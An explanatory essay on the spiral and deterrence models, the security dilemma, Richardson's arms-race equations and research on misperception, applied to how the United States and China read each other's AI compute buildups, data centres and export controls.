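# Misperception and the Spiral Model in US–China AI Competition

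## What is the spiral model, and when does the opposite model fit?

The spiral model, from the study of international relations, describes how two states that mainly want to be safe can frighten each other into a contest neither wanted. Scholars developed it during the Cold War with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China watch each other's progress in that field, and much of what they see is hard to interpret. Suppose an American company announces a data centre that will hold several hundred thousand specialised chips, and the White House praises the plan. An official in Beijing could see this as a business decision to serve customers, or as a bid for dominance, since the same chips could also train a system for breaking into Chinese networks. An official in Washington could interpret a Chinese announcement on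 the same scale in either way.

Such an announcement is an ambiguous move, an observable act that two very different kinds of state might perform. A security seeker, meaning a state that would rather both sides hold back than gain an advantage, might build the data centre. So might an expansionist state, which would exploit an advantage even if it felt safe. The danger in the spiral model is that a hostile response to a security seeker can create the enemy it was meant to stop. In the opposite model, the deterrence model, conflict grows because concessions convince an aggressor that its opponent is weak.

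### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term, traced the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) to the lack of any authority above the groups concerned. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them. The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached nearly the same idea at about the same time but was more pessimistic. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear age, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

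In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted states with individuals protecting themselves in ordinary life. A householder can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets, and only a criminal has reason to object. States seldom have ways to protect themselves that don't threaten others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended.

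Jervis modeled the security dilemma as a game in which each state either holds back or arms. A security seeker ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as mutual restraint, arming alone, both states arming, and holding back while its rival arms. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone helps, but who will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. Two security seekers can therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still arm, because neither wants to be caught unarmed. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force in the dilemma. A state that could not survive being cheated has to act on the first ambiguous sign, while a more secure state can wait to see what its rival is doing. If both states are expansionist and would rather arm alone than have both hold back, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

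He found a clear example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone, and lines on both sides. He admitted that if both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. But he thought a Russian line alone would be much worse, so he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility of neither country building.

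Jervis argued that two conditions make the security dilemma worse. The first is that offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He asked how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, each side can respond with a smaller buildup than the last, and the exchange dies out, but if it takes two dollars, the exchange continues. An offensive advantage may also reward striking first, in which case governments cannot wait for clear evidence before they react.

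The other aggravating condition is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike. When they differ, states that only want security can recognise one another by what they build, and can spot an expansionist state the same way. Jervis noted that a transport facility alarms a rival more if it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose can then explain it. A large data centre has obvious commercial value, which an expansionist state would also enjoy, so building one reveals very little about a state's intentions. Even plainly defensive works can mislead. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected fortifications in the west to change the foreign policies of central European countries, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany to help them.

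The worst case is one where offence has the advantage and preparations for attack look the same as preparations for defence. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to it. He called the reverse case, where defence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look different, doubly stable. He thought most of history was closer to a mixed case, where defence has the advantage but it is hard to infer intentions from weapons. States that only want security can often manage in that world, because they can react slowly and still be safe. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, making AI capabilities more defensive, or their purposes easier to see, would help much less.

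### Opposite mistakes

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Jervis set out the spiral model and its opposite, the deterrence model, in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera condensed that chapter into a student handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, available on MIT OpenCourseWare. In both models, a government adopts a policy expecting its rival to behave better, but the rival behaves worse.

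| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the first state does | Threatens or punishes its rival | Makes concessions to its rival |
| What it wrongly expects | The punishment will make the rival behave better | The concession will make the rival behave better |
| How the rival reacts | Out of fear or anger, it widens its aims or grows readier to use force | It concludes that pressure works and demands more |
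| What happens next | The first state decides its punishment was too mild and adds to it | The first state turns firm, and the rival wrongly dismisses the new threats |
| Prescription | Conciliate | Stand firm |

In a spiral version of the data-centre story, Beijing answers the American announcement with a crash programme to show that it will not accept a position of weakness. Washington sees the programme as hostile and cuts off China's access to more chips, which Beijing takes as proof of what it already suspected. In a deterrence version, Washington answers a Chinese buildup by offering to slow its own work, in the hope that Beijing will do the same. Beijing infers that the buildup frightened the Americans, speeds up, and does not believe them when they later say they will concede no more.

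A spiral requires both fear and an assumption by each government that the other knows it to be harmless. Each then sees no honest reason for its rival to object, so it treats any objection as evidence of bad intent. Jervis quoted Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, telling a Senate committee in 1949 that any nation complaining about the NATO treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". Acheson did not seem to consider that a government with no plans to attack anyone might find the alliance alarming.

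Some self-feeding conflicts involve no mistake. A state may know that its arms threaten a neighbour but see no other way to protect itself, and the neighbour then reacts as expected. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera calls this a tragedy and prefers the term "security dilemma" for it, keeping "spiral model" for conflicts that depend on misperception. He describes two blunders that can drive them. A government may overestimate how readily others give in to threats, or it may fail to see what its rival regards as a vital interest. In 1950, for example, the United States failed to see that China wanted American forces kept far from the Yalu, the river between China and Korea. Better information about the rival can correct a blunder, but it does little for a tragedy because both governments already understand their situation.

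### Which model fits which rival?

Threats and inducements sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, but Van Evera points out that the choice between them matters most when one works and the other makes things worse. The argument over which was which became very heated during the Cold War. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, thought the two camps disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about values or how states behave in general. He complained that the spiral theorists had supplied little evidence for their assumption that it was basically a satisfied power acting out of fear. He later gave the standard example of the harm such an assumption can do. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited and legitimate, which would have been a suitable policy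 if they had been.

Van Evera's first condition for choosing is therefore whether the rival wants much more than it now declares. An expansionist state usually knows that it is expansionist and assumes that others know too, so it reads any concession as weakness. But he adds that the rival's view of itself also matters, a point people tend to leave out. Some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors. His example is Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, which he describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Such a government sees punishment as an unprovoked attack, so conciliation may be safer. Firmness is safest against a rival that knows it is expansionist, because such a rival is only probing to find out whether others have noticed its aims.

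Legitimacy works in much the same way. Giving in to an illegitimate claim signals a wider weakness than giving in to a fair one, because it sets a wider precedent. Standing firm is more dangerous when the rival sincerely thinks its demand is just.

Strength matters because a strong state is more likely than a weak one to think it won a concession by threatening, rather than by having a good case. Some concessions also give the rival resources that add to its power. Van Evera calls such resources cumulative, meaning that a state that gains them can take things it could not take before, and may expand its aims accordingly. AI chips are a likely example, because a government that lets its rival buy more of them also lets it gain compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and so build systems that were previously out of reach.

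The last two conditions are fairly easy to judge for the United States and China. Each faces a strong rival, and compute is cumulative, so each has some reason to be wary of generous concessions. Aims, self-image and legitimacy are much harder to judge, and the choice of model depends mainly on them. Both governments have to assess each other on these points at the same time.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, thought the choice between the two models was too narrow. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he treated greed and insecurity as separate features of a state. By "greedy" he meant what is here called expansionist, but only where the state wants to expand for reasons other than security. The spiral model assumes a rival that is insecure and not greedy, while the deterrence model assumes one that is greedy and secure. The most important case they leave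 out is a state that is both greedy and insecure, which wants more than it has and also fears losing what it has.

A state driven by both fear and greed is hard to deal with because threats may restrain its ambitions but make it more afraid, while concessions may reassure it but also encourage it to seek more. One option is to be firm by means that are hard to use for attack. Glaser observes that wanting to make an adversary feel less insecure is a reason to avoid offensive military doctrines, though it does not always rule them out. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is motivated by fear or greed may end up with a similar policy. Glaser still distinguishes the two cases, because a rival's mixed motives would remain even if the observer had no doubt about them.

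His point also means that showing a state wanted to expand, or even wanted a war, does not refute a spiral explanation of its conduct. Glaser argues that to discredit the spiral model in the case of Germany in 1914, a critic would have to show that insecurity did not make war attractive to the Germans. Likewise, proof that Beijing or Washington wants to lead the world in AI would not settle whether that desire comes from fear.

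The deterrence model also rests on assumptions that its users may not notice. Glaser lists five: the adversary is highly expansionist, the two sides have few interests in common, the adversary knows that its opponent has no designs on it, the adversary takes concessions as weakness, and backing down on one issue damages credibility on all the others. Most of these are not fixed assumptions of deterrence theory in general. A government can think it prudent to deter a rival without believing all five.

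### How a spiral runs

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put arms races into a pair of equations, and the spiral theorists of the Cold War drew on his work as well as on psychology. The equations are:

x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the levels of arms held by two states, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which those levels change, say per year. For AI, x and y might stand for the amount of compute each side devotes to uses the other fears. The letter k measures how strongly the first state reacts to each unit its rival holds, and l does the same for the second state. The letters a and b measure how much the expense of the arms each state already has discourages it from building more. The letters g and h stand for motives to build that don't depend on how much the other state has, such as old grievances or ambition. Goodwill would make them negative.

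The symmetric case, in which both states behave identically, shows most of what matters. Then x and y are equal, l equals k, b equals a, h equals g, and the two equations collapse into one:

x′ = g − (a − k)x

If a is larger than k, building stops when x reaches g/(a − k). Suppose a = 0.5, g = 10 and k = 0.3, and both sides start from nothing. Each begins by adding 10 units a year. The pace halves by the time each holds 25 units and falls to zero at 50, where the drag of 25 cancels a reaction of 15 and a grievance of 10. If k is 0.45 instead, both sides are still adding 7.5 units a year at 50, and they level off only at 200. If k is 0.5, the drag and the reaction cancel out, so each side keeps adding 10 units a year without end. If k is above 0.5, the race accelerates. With k = 0.6, for example, each side adds 20 units a year when it holds 100, and 30 when it holds 200.

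Exaggerated fear has the same effect as a larger k. If each government overestimates what its rival has by half, and reacts to that estimate with a strength of 0.3, it will behave as if k were 0.45. The level at which the two governments stop then quadruples from 50 to 200, although neither has become greedier or more aggrieved.

Misperception can do harm even when only one side is mistaken. If one side has a reaction of 0.45 and the other keeps to 0.3, the fearful side settles at about 83 and the calm one at about 70. The calm government ends up 20 units above where it would have stopped against an equally calm rival, though it responded in its usual way. Its calm does keep the race finite, because the two sides settle as long as k times l is smaller than a times b. With l at 0.3, the other side's k would have to reach about 0.83 before the race escalated without limit.

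These numbers are related to the offence–defence balance. When defence is cheap, a state can restore its security with a small response, so k is low. Jervis remarked that Richardson's theory fits the years before the First World War well. He attributed this to governments' belief that attackers would win quickly, which made their military budgets react sharply to increases on the other side.

But the equations don't explain why states react as they do. A frightened state and one determined to stay ahead might both react with a strength of 0.45, and their arsenals would then grow along the same curve. The deterrence model is also hard to express in this form, because a positive l assumes that any cut by the first state slows the second one's building. Modeling an expansionist state that builds faster because its rival has cut back would require a negative l, at least for a while.

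Data centres are also harder to interpret than battleships because they have paying customers. Demand from those customers would push up g and h, and their revenue would reduce the drag in a and b. American and Chinese compute could therefore climb together for years even with k and l both at zero, each country responding only to its own market. That would look like a race to an official who sees only two rising lines.

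## Why do governments read ambiguous moves as hostile?

An official who sees computing power growing in both countries still has to decide what that growth means. Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* sets out fourteen hypotheses about how officials misjudge other states, and supports them with psychology experiments and episodes from diplomatic history. The article shows that such mistakes happen and offers reasons for them, but it cannot show how common they are because it does not count how often each one occurs.

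### Seeing what one expects

Most of Jervis's hypotheses build on the first, which is that people fit new information into beliefs they already hold. They do this more when the information is ambiguous and when they feel sure of the belief. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. People took longer to identify these cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards. After spotting one trick card, they recognised others much faster. But if a wrong guess had seemed to fit early on, almost nothing could change their minds.

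Suppose a Chinese company releases a powerful AI model that anyone can download for free. An American official who thinks China wants to dominate AI will see an attempt to ruin American competitors, while a colleague who considers the company an ordinary business will see a bid for customers. Because the release fits both views, it gives neither official a reason to reconsider.

Jervis thought people often forget that evidence for their own view may fit another view equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and their early course seemed to confirm this. But ships going to invade Norway would have taken the same course at first. Jervis thought the two governments should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, though he did not call it foolish.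 A data centre can also fit more than one interpretation equally well.

People can explain away facts that contradict a belief more easily when the facts arrive one at a time than when they arrive together. If a Chinese site turned out to hold fewer chips than expected, a suspicious American official could find a reason to discount it, and then do the same with another site a month later. He would have more trouble discounting twenty such sites if their figures came out on the same day.

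The beliefs that shape how officials read ambiguous moves come partly from training. In one experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis notes that nobody could say which group saw the pictures more accurately. Likewise, an intelligence officer who has spent years tracing smuggled chips may be suspicious of a large Chinese chip order that a trade official sees as stockpiling.

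History also leads officials to read ambiguous moves as hostile. Jervis remarked that Hitler's career does not change the odds that another state is an aggressor, but it makes officials quicker to see one. He thought a past event has more influence if it was recent, had grave consequences or involved the official personally. Someone who built a career on warning about China's rise, and whom critics once dismissed, may be especially ready to see the next Chinese AI project as further proof.

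How people interpret a move also depends on what they are already thinking about. In November 1941 Washington warned the American commander at Pearl Harbor, General Short, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Similarly, an official who has spent the morning on a network intrusion could read a report on a Chinese chip order differently from one who has been studying cloud-computing prices.

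### Seeing a single plan

Officials also tend to see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Jervis thought this happens because outsiders see the final policy but little of the bargaining that produced it. They then infer a rational purpose behind the policy, although they know their own government's decisions can't be explained that way.

Governments can easily mistake a private firm's investment for a state plan. A Chinese internet company might order chips because its chatbot has too many users, and an analyst in Washington might treat the order as a step in a national programme. An analyst in Beijing could make the same mistake about an American cloud company. Beijing might also overestimate how far Americans agree with one another. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) questions the conventional wisdom that the United States has had a consensus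 on China for about a decade.

Governments sometimes direct companies. Jervis's hypothesis gives an analyst a reason to check whether the state was involved in a purchase, but it does not show that it was not.

Governments can mistake disobedience by another government's subordinates for official policy. In the late 1880s Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Something similar could happen if Beijing ordered its AI laboratories to stop training a dangerous kind of system and one of them carried on. American officials might see concealed racing, in which a government professes restraint while secretly continuing the effort, even though Beijing would see disobedience.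 But a government that was racing in secret would also have good reason to blame a disobedient laboratory, so American officials could learn little from that explanation alone.

Contacts between governments can also mislead in the opposite direction. A state learns much about a foreign government from that government's foreign ministry, and may mistake the ministry's position for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies misjudged Japan's readiness to send troops to Siberia without American agreement, partly because their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, who was in a minority. Diplomats who negotiate about AI safety may know little about what their own security services are building, so their sincere assurances could make their government look more restrained than it is.

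### Assuming that one's own intentions are obvious

A government that isn't hiding its intentions tends to assume that others can see them. Jervis thought long deliberation makes this worse, because people who have spent months on a decision forget how much background others need to understand it. He cites the first eighteen months of the Second World War, when Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on which targets they bombed. Each wrongly thought the enemy understood its limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam. Neither could bomb as accurately as it believed, which made the limits even harder to see from the ground.

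American officials might spend a year writing a rule on chip exports, argue over each exemption, and come to see the exemptions as proof that their aims are narrow. Chinese officials, who attended none of those meetings, would see a rule that cuts their country off from the best chips. If they objected, the Americans might react as Acheson did to complaints about NATO.

Seeing how others view one's own country can also be unpleasant. Jervis quotes Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, responding to a 1907 memorandum on the German threat. Sanderson suggested that a foreigner reading the British press must picture the empire as a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Jervis adds that few other Englishmen could have been persuaded that anyone saw them this way.

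Governments may find it even harder to accept that a rival has entirely different goals. American officials who believe that the first country to build superhuman AI will control the future may assume that Beijing is also trying to build it first. If Chinese leaders were mainly interested in automating factories, these officials might doubt it and suspect that every new factory system was meant to hide work on superhuman AI.

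All this contributes to what Jervis thought was a general tendency to see other states as more hostile than they are. A government might hear of a Chinese advance in writing software and assume that a military version already exists. Jervis gives institutional reasons as well as psychological ones, including that parts of every bureaucracy regard suspicion as their job and that officials often think it safest to assume the worst. His evidence was that he knew of more cases in which statesmen wrongly expected an attack on their interests than in which a future aggressor lulled them. That impression could be right, but it depends on which cases historians have chosen to study.

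### Character and circumstance

Jervis noticed that when a rival does what officials want, they overestimate their own influence on it. When it does something they dislike, they attribute the act to the rival's own aims and overlook their part in provoking it. An American official might credit export controls if China slowed a large AI project but blame Chinese ambition if China sped it up, though China could have been reacting to the controls in both cases.

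The second half of this pattern is attribution bias, the tendency to explain a rival's conduct by its character and one's own by circumstances. This bias can drive a spiral largely on its own. Each government believes circumstances force it to build, but attributes its rival's building to the rival's character.

People tend to explain their own bad acts by circumstances and other people's by character. The psychologist Bertram Malle found this pattern when he pooled 173 published studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006). He found the reverse for good acts, which people tended to explain by character when the acts were their own and by circumstances when they were someone else's. Psychologists had for decades considered it well established that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character, whether the acts are good or bad. Malle found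 almost no such difference on average. His estimates ran from about −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.

Malle's result is evidence against attribution bias as a general law. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's account, because Jervis had already separated welcome acts from unwelcome ones, and a rival's arms buildup is unwelcome. The result does suggest that the bias sets in later than people often suppose. An official who sees a Chinese data centre as an ordinary investment has nothing bad to explain. Once he has decided it is a threat, the bias is more likely, and it may stop him from asking whether American policy had anything to do with it.

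Culture may also affect how officials interpret a rival's moves. *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), Allison Abbe's monograph for the US Army War College, reviews research in which American observers favoured simple explanations based on character, while East Asian observers considered a wider range of influences. Explaining American conduct by circumstances could still lead Chinese officials to expect hostility, since they might think any leading power in America's position would try to hold China back. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though the gap may be narrowing as American views worsen.

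### The bad-faith image

A bad-faith image is a fixed belief that a rival is hostile, which makes even its conciliatory acts look like tricks or signs of weakness. The political scientist Ole Holsti developed the idea from the public statements of John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. *Cognitive Dynamics and Images of the Enemy* (1967) compares how Dulles described Soviet conduct, strength and success with how he judged the Soviet Union overall.

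Dulles sometimes acknowledged that Soviet policy had become less hostile, but his general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed about as bad as before. He attributed the improvement to weakness or failure, explaining cuts to the Soviet army, for example, by economic difficulties. He therefore saw better Soviet behaviour as evidence that pressure was working and should continue.

Holsti worked from public speeches and press conferences, and Dulles, as a secretary of state who wanted Congress to keep funding defence, had political reasons to sound unmoved. The study also could not show that Dulles was wrong about the Soviet army, since a government short of money may well cut its forces. The study is useful because it shows how opposite kinds of evidence can be read as confirming the same belief. If both Soviet hostility and Soviet moderation confirm Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, very little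 could count against it.

Officials could easily treat a pause in AI development the same way. Suppose an American company stopped training its largest model because an internal test had alarmed its engineers. A Chinese official with a bad-faith image might conclude that the company had run out of electricity or moved the work to a secret site. Both explanations are possible, which makes the image hard to dislodge. Jervis recommended that officials decide in advance which events would count for and against their beliefs. An official who cannot name anything the rival could do that would change his mind probably holds a bad-faith image, whether or not the rival is hostile.

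### Reasonable suspicion

Jervis warned the spiral theorists of his day against concluding that suspicious governments are irrational. Nobody can interpret a fact without some prior theory, and anyone who revised his theory after every awkward observation would never learn much. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande missed a chance to discover Neptune because he distrusted an observation in which a star seemed to have moved. But scientists often have to dismiss odd readings, and most of the ones they dismiss are errors.

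Officials have even more reason to hold on to their theories because a rival may be trying to deceive them. Charles Osgood, one of the spiral theorists, thought Westerners were illogical to distrust any proposal that Moscow praised. Jervis replied that this distrust is perfectly logical for someone who already believes Moscow is aggressive. He also denied that people who turn out to be right are always more open-minded. He saw no basic difference in how Churchill and Chamberlain used evidence, since both fitted each Nazi move into their existing beliefs.

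He did suggest a way to detect real psychological pressure. An official should be wary if several of his beliefs support the same policy but have little logical connection. For example, most Americans who thought it important to win in Vietnam also thought the war could be won. An official today might believe that China seeks dominance, that export controls work well and that faster AI development carries little risk of accidents. Any of these could be true, but China's aims have no bearing on the chance of an accident, so it is suspicious if everyone who believes the first also believes the last.

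Even a real tendency to overestimate hostility may be worth keeping. Jervis pointed out that officials have to weigh how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A government might accept many false alarms, in which it treats a harmless move as a violation, if it thought a single missed violation would be a disaster.

Andrew Kydd extended this argument in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) by showing that two states can fall into a spiral even if both reason correctly from what they know. They need only be uncertain about each other's motives and about what the other side believes about theirs.

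A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose Washington is a security seeker. It values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2, and holding back while Beijing races at 0. If p is the probability that Beijing holds back, the two choices are worth:

Hold back: 4p

Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is the better choice for Washington only if p, the probability that Beijing will hold back, is greater than two-thirds. Suppose Washington is 80 per cent sure that Beijing is also a security seeker, which is a fairly trusting view, but thinks there is a one in four chance that a security seeker would race out of fear. Then p is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so Washington races.

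Beijing may be making the same calculation. When it sees Washington race, it cannot tell whether the motive is fear or ambition. But an expansionist state would certainly have raced and a security seeker only might have, so Beijing has reason to become more suspicious. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much more suspicious it should become. Washington then sees a more suspicious Beijing, and its estimate of 60 per cent starts to look too high.

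Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), in Foreign Affairs, applies this kind of reasoning to President Obama's "pivot to Asia." It refers to research by Kydd and by Glaser himself on how states that only want security can come to look greedy. A country may enlarge its army for an extra margin of protection, and its rival may see that margin as excessive. Glaser thinks the pivot, which the United States undertook as China's conventional forces grew, had this kind of effect.

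Kydd's argument changes which remedies should work. If governments exaggerate threats because of bias, better analysis inside each government should help. But in the numerical example, Washington's analysis is already sound, and Washington would race even if that analysis were perfect. Washington lacks reassuring evidence of a kind that an expansionist Beijing would have been unlikely to provide.

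### Imagining the other side's view

Misreading may come from failing to see how a rival views things. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested whether asking people to take the rival's perspective would help. They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, in which members of each public judged the other country. Both publics, especially China's, reacted in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed which policies they preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation.

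The effect of imagining an adversary's perspective depended on what people already believed about that adversary, so the same exercise could make one person more conciliatory and another more aggressive. This may be because people base the imagined perspective on their existing beliefs. Someone who believes that Beijing wants to dominate AI will probably imagine planning to dominate AI when they take Beijing's perspective.

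People may also try hard to understand a fear and still get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) surveyed 839 people in the United States. Half rated climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of harm it might cause, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had plausibly given, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

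People who thought the issue was dangerous could guess why others feared it. Guesses from people who did not share the fear fell within the plausible range less often than random answers would have. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but had a mistaken idea of why others were afraid. Sharing a party or ideology with the worried people mattered less than sharing their sense of danger. Thinking first about worried people's emotions did not help.

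The participants in this experiment were telling the truth and lived in the same country. An American official who thinks his country's AI systems threaten nobody is in the same position as the participants who did not share the fear, but he must also guess across a language barrier what frightens a government with many secrets. Better knowledge of the rival might still help him. Abbe recommends that officials collect information about the other side's view, because if they only imagine it, they may just repeat their own assumptions.

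Reminding people of reassuring facts doesn't seem to help much either. For *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), Bell and Quek ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Reading a survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of good relations, so the result is better evidence about the effect of talking points than about the effect of treaties.

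Casler and Groves argue in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* that people who can see issues from other countries' viewpoints are more willing to support international agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. Perspective-taking may therefore help more when people are considering a treaty than when they are judging a threat.

### Whether strength brings calm

Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling powerful makes officials feel more threatened, whereas most theories of international relations assume that a stronger state feels safer. Psychologists have found that powerful people pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feelings, stereotypes and prior beliefs. In Pomeroy's view, these habits lead officials to exaggerate threats.

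In one study, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All of them learned that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. Some led a much more powerful country with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the programme, and the rest led an equally powerful country with a 10 per cent chance. Participants leading the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often harbour aggressive intentions towards China.

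A second experiment, with 1,434 adults in the United States, added a group that led a much weaker country with only a 5 per cent chance of success. Compared with that group, leaders of the powerful country rated the neighbour's intentions 0.24 points more aggressive on a seven-point scale, and their support for attacking was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

The effect on perceived threat is real but small, and the design leaves some doubt about its cause. Pomeroy varied the country's power and its chance of a successful attack together. Anyone might be more willing to attack with a 90 per cent chance of success than with a 5 per cent chance, and might then call the neighbour aggressive to justify the choice. One of his measures of intuitive thinking was agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later, but careful calculation could lead to the same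 answer when the chance of success is 90 per cent. Pomeroy also shows that people who generally trust their hunches answered these questions in a similar way, which supports his interpretation but does not rule out the simpler one.

Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. Pomeroy cites one by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero in which people with stronger militaries saw less threat, and another by Tomz and Weeks in which the military balance had no effect on support for aggression.

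Pomeroy looked for the same pattern among people closer to government. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to call the United States a threat. Each one-unit rise on his scale of perceived power roughly doubled the odds of that answer. Respondents who thought Russian power had grown also saw more danger from NATO expansion and more hostility from Ukraine. The survey cannot show which belief came first, and someone who accepted the Kremlin's account would probably have believed both that Russia was strong and that it had enemies. Pomeroy tried to account for this by controlling for membership in the ruling party.

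He then examined 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, containing over 142 million words. He used a computer model to measure how closely terms for American strength and weakness were associated with terms for threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Threat terms were more closely associated with strength than with weakness. This is useful evidence because officials wrote many of the documents in secret and had less reason to perform for the public. But an official who wants money for a new weapon may praise American strength and warn of Soviet threats in the same memorandum, and this would produce the same association in the model as fear would.

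Pomeroy warns that strengthening the sense of American power over China is likely to make Americans see China as more threatening, so if he is right, a lead in AI may not make Washington less suspicious of Beijing. The same could happen in Beijing, since he found that a sense of rising power also makes people feel more threatened. In Richardson's equations, a larger arsenal could then raise k, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival. The experiments are too small and artificial to show by how much.

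### Groups and first impressions

Leaders rarely judge a rival alone, but their advisers may not correct their mistakes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how individuals and groups judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its determination to stand firm. Groups started with significantly higher estimates of resolve than individuals did. They also updated less on new information, including costly signals, which are acts that a state with different intentions would be less willing to take.

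A state that only wants security may still defend its chip supply with great resolve, so the high first estimates do not show that groups exaggerate aggressive intent. The reluctance to update is more relevant to spirals, because it suggests that a committee could keep its first view of a Chinese AI programme even after Beijing had given something up to show restraint. But a group may be right to barely update if its first estimate rests on good evidence and the new signal is easy to fake.

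In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues studied biases that favour conflict, including rejecting a proposal because a rival made it and assuming that harm was deliberate. Across three experiments, groups were as prone to these biases as individuals. Giving the group a leader did not significantly reduce them, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones.

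This casts some doubt on one of Jervis's proposals. He wanted governments to appoint devil's advocates to argue for unpopular interpretations, and thought they would do it better if they believed what they said. Ordinary diversity does not seem to be enough, and the experiments do not show whether someone assigned to argue that a Chinese data centre is harmless would do any better.

### From survey respondents to leaders

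Most people in these experiments had never made a foreign policy decision, but this is less of a problem than it may appear. In *Re-Assessing Elite–Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their political attitudes came from the make-up of the groups rather than from elites' policy expertise.

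If an experiment shows that a sense of power makes ordinary people slightly more suspicious, it is reasonable to expect that it makes officials more suspicious too, though the effect may be larger or smaller. A survey respondent reads a paragraph about an imaginary country and answers a minute later with nothing at stake, whereas a leader may have known the rival for decades, sees secret intelligence and can ask for more. Some of these differences should reduce error. But long experience also gives people firmer beliefs, and Jervis expected firmer beliefs to have more influence on how people interpret ambiguous evidence.

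Time pressure may make leaders more likely to see a rival's move as hostile. In another of Pomeroy's experiments, Americans considered a future crisis over Taiwan, and those who had to answer quickly were more likely to see China as aggressive and a serious threat. A government that has a month to study a Chinese data centre is in a better position to judge China's intentions than one that believes it must respond to an AI breakthrough within days.

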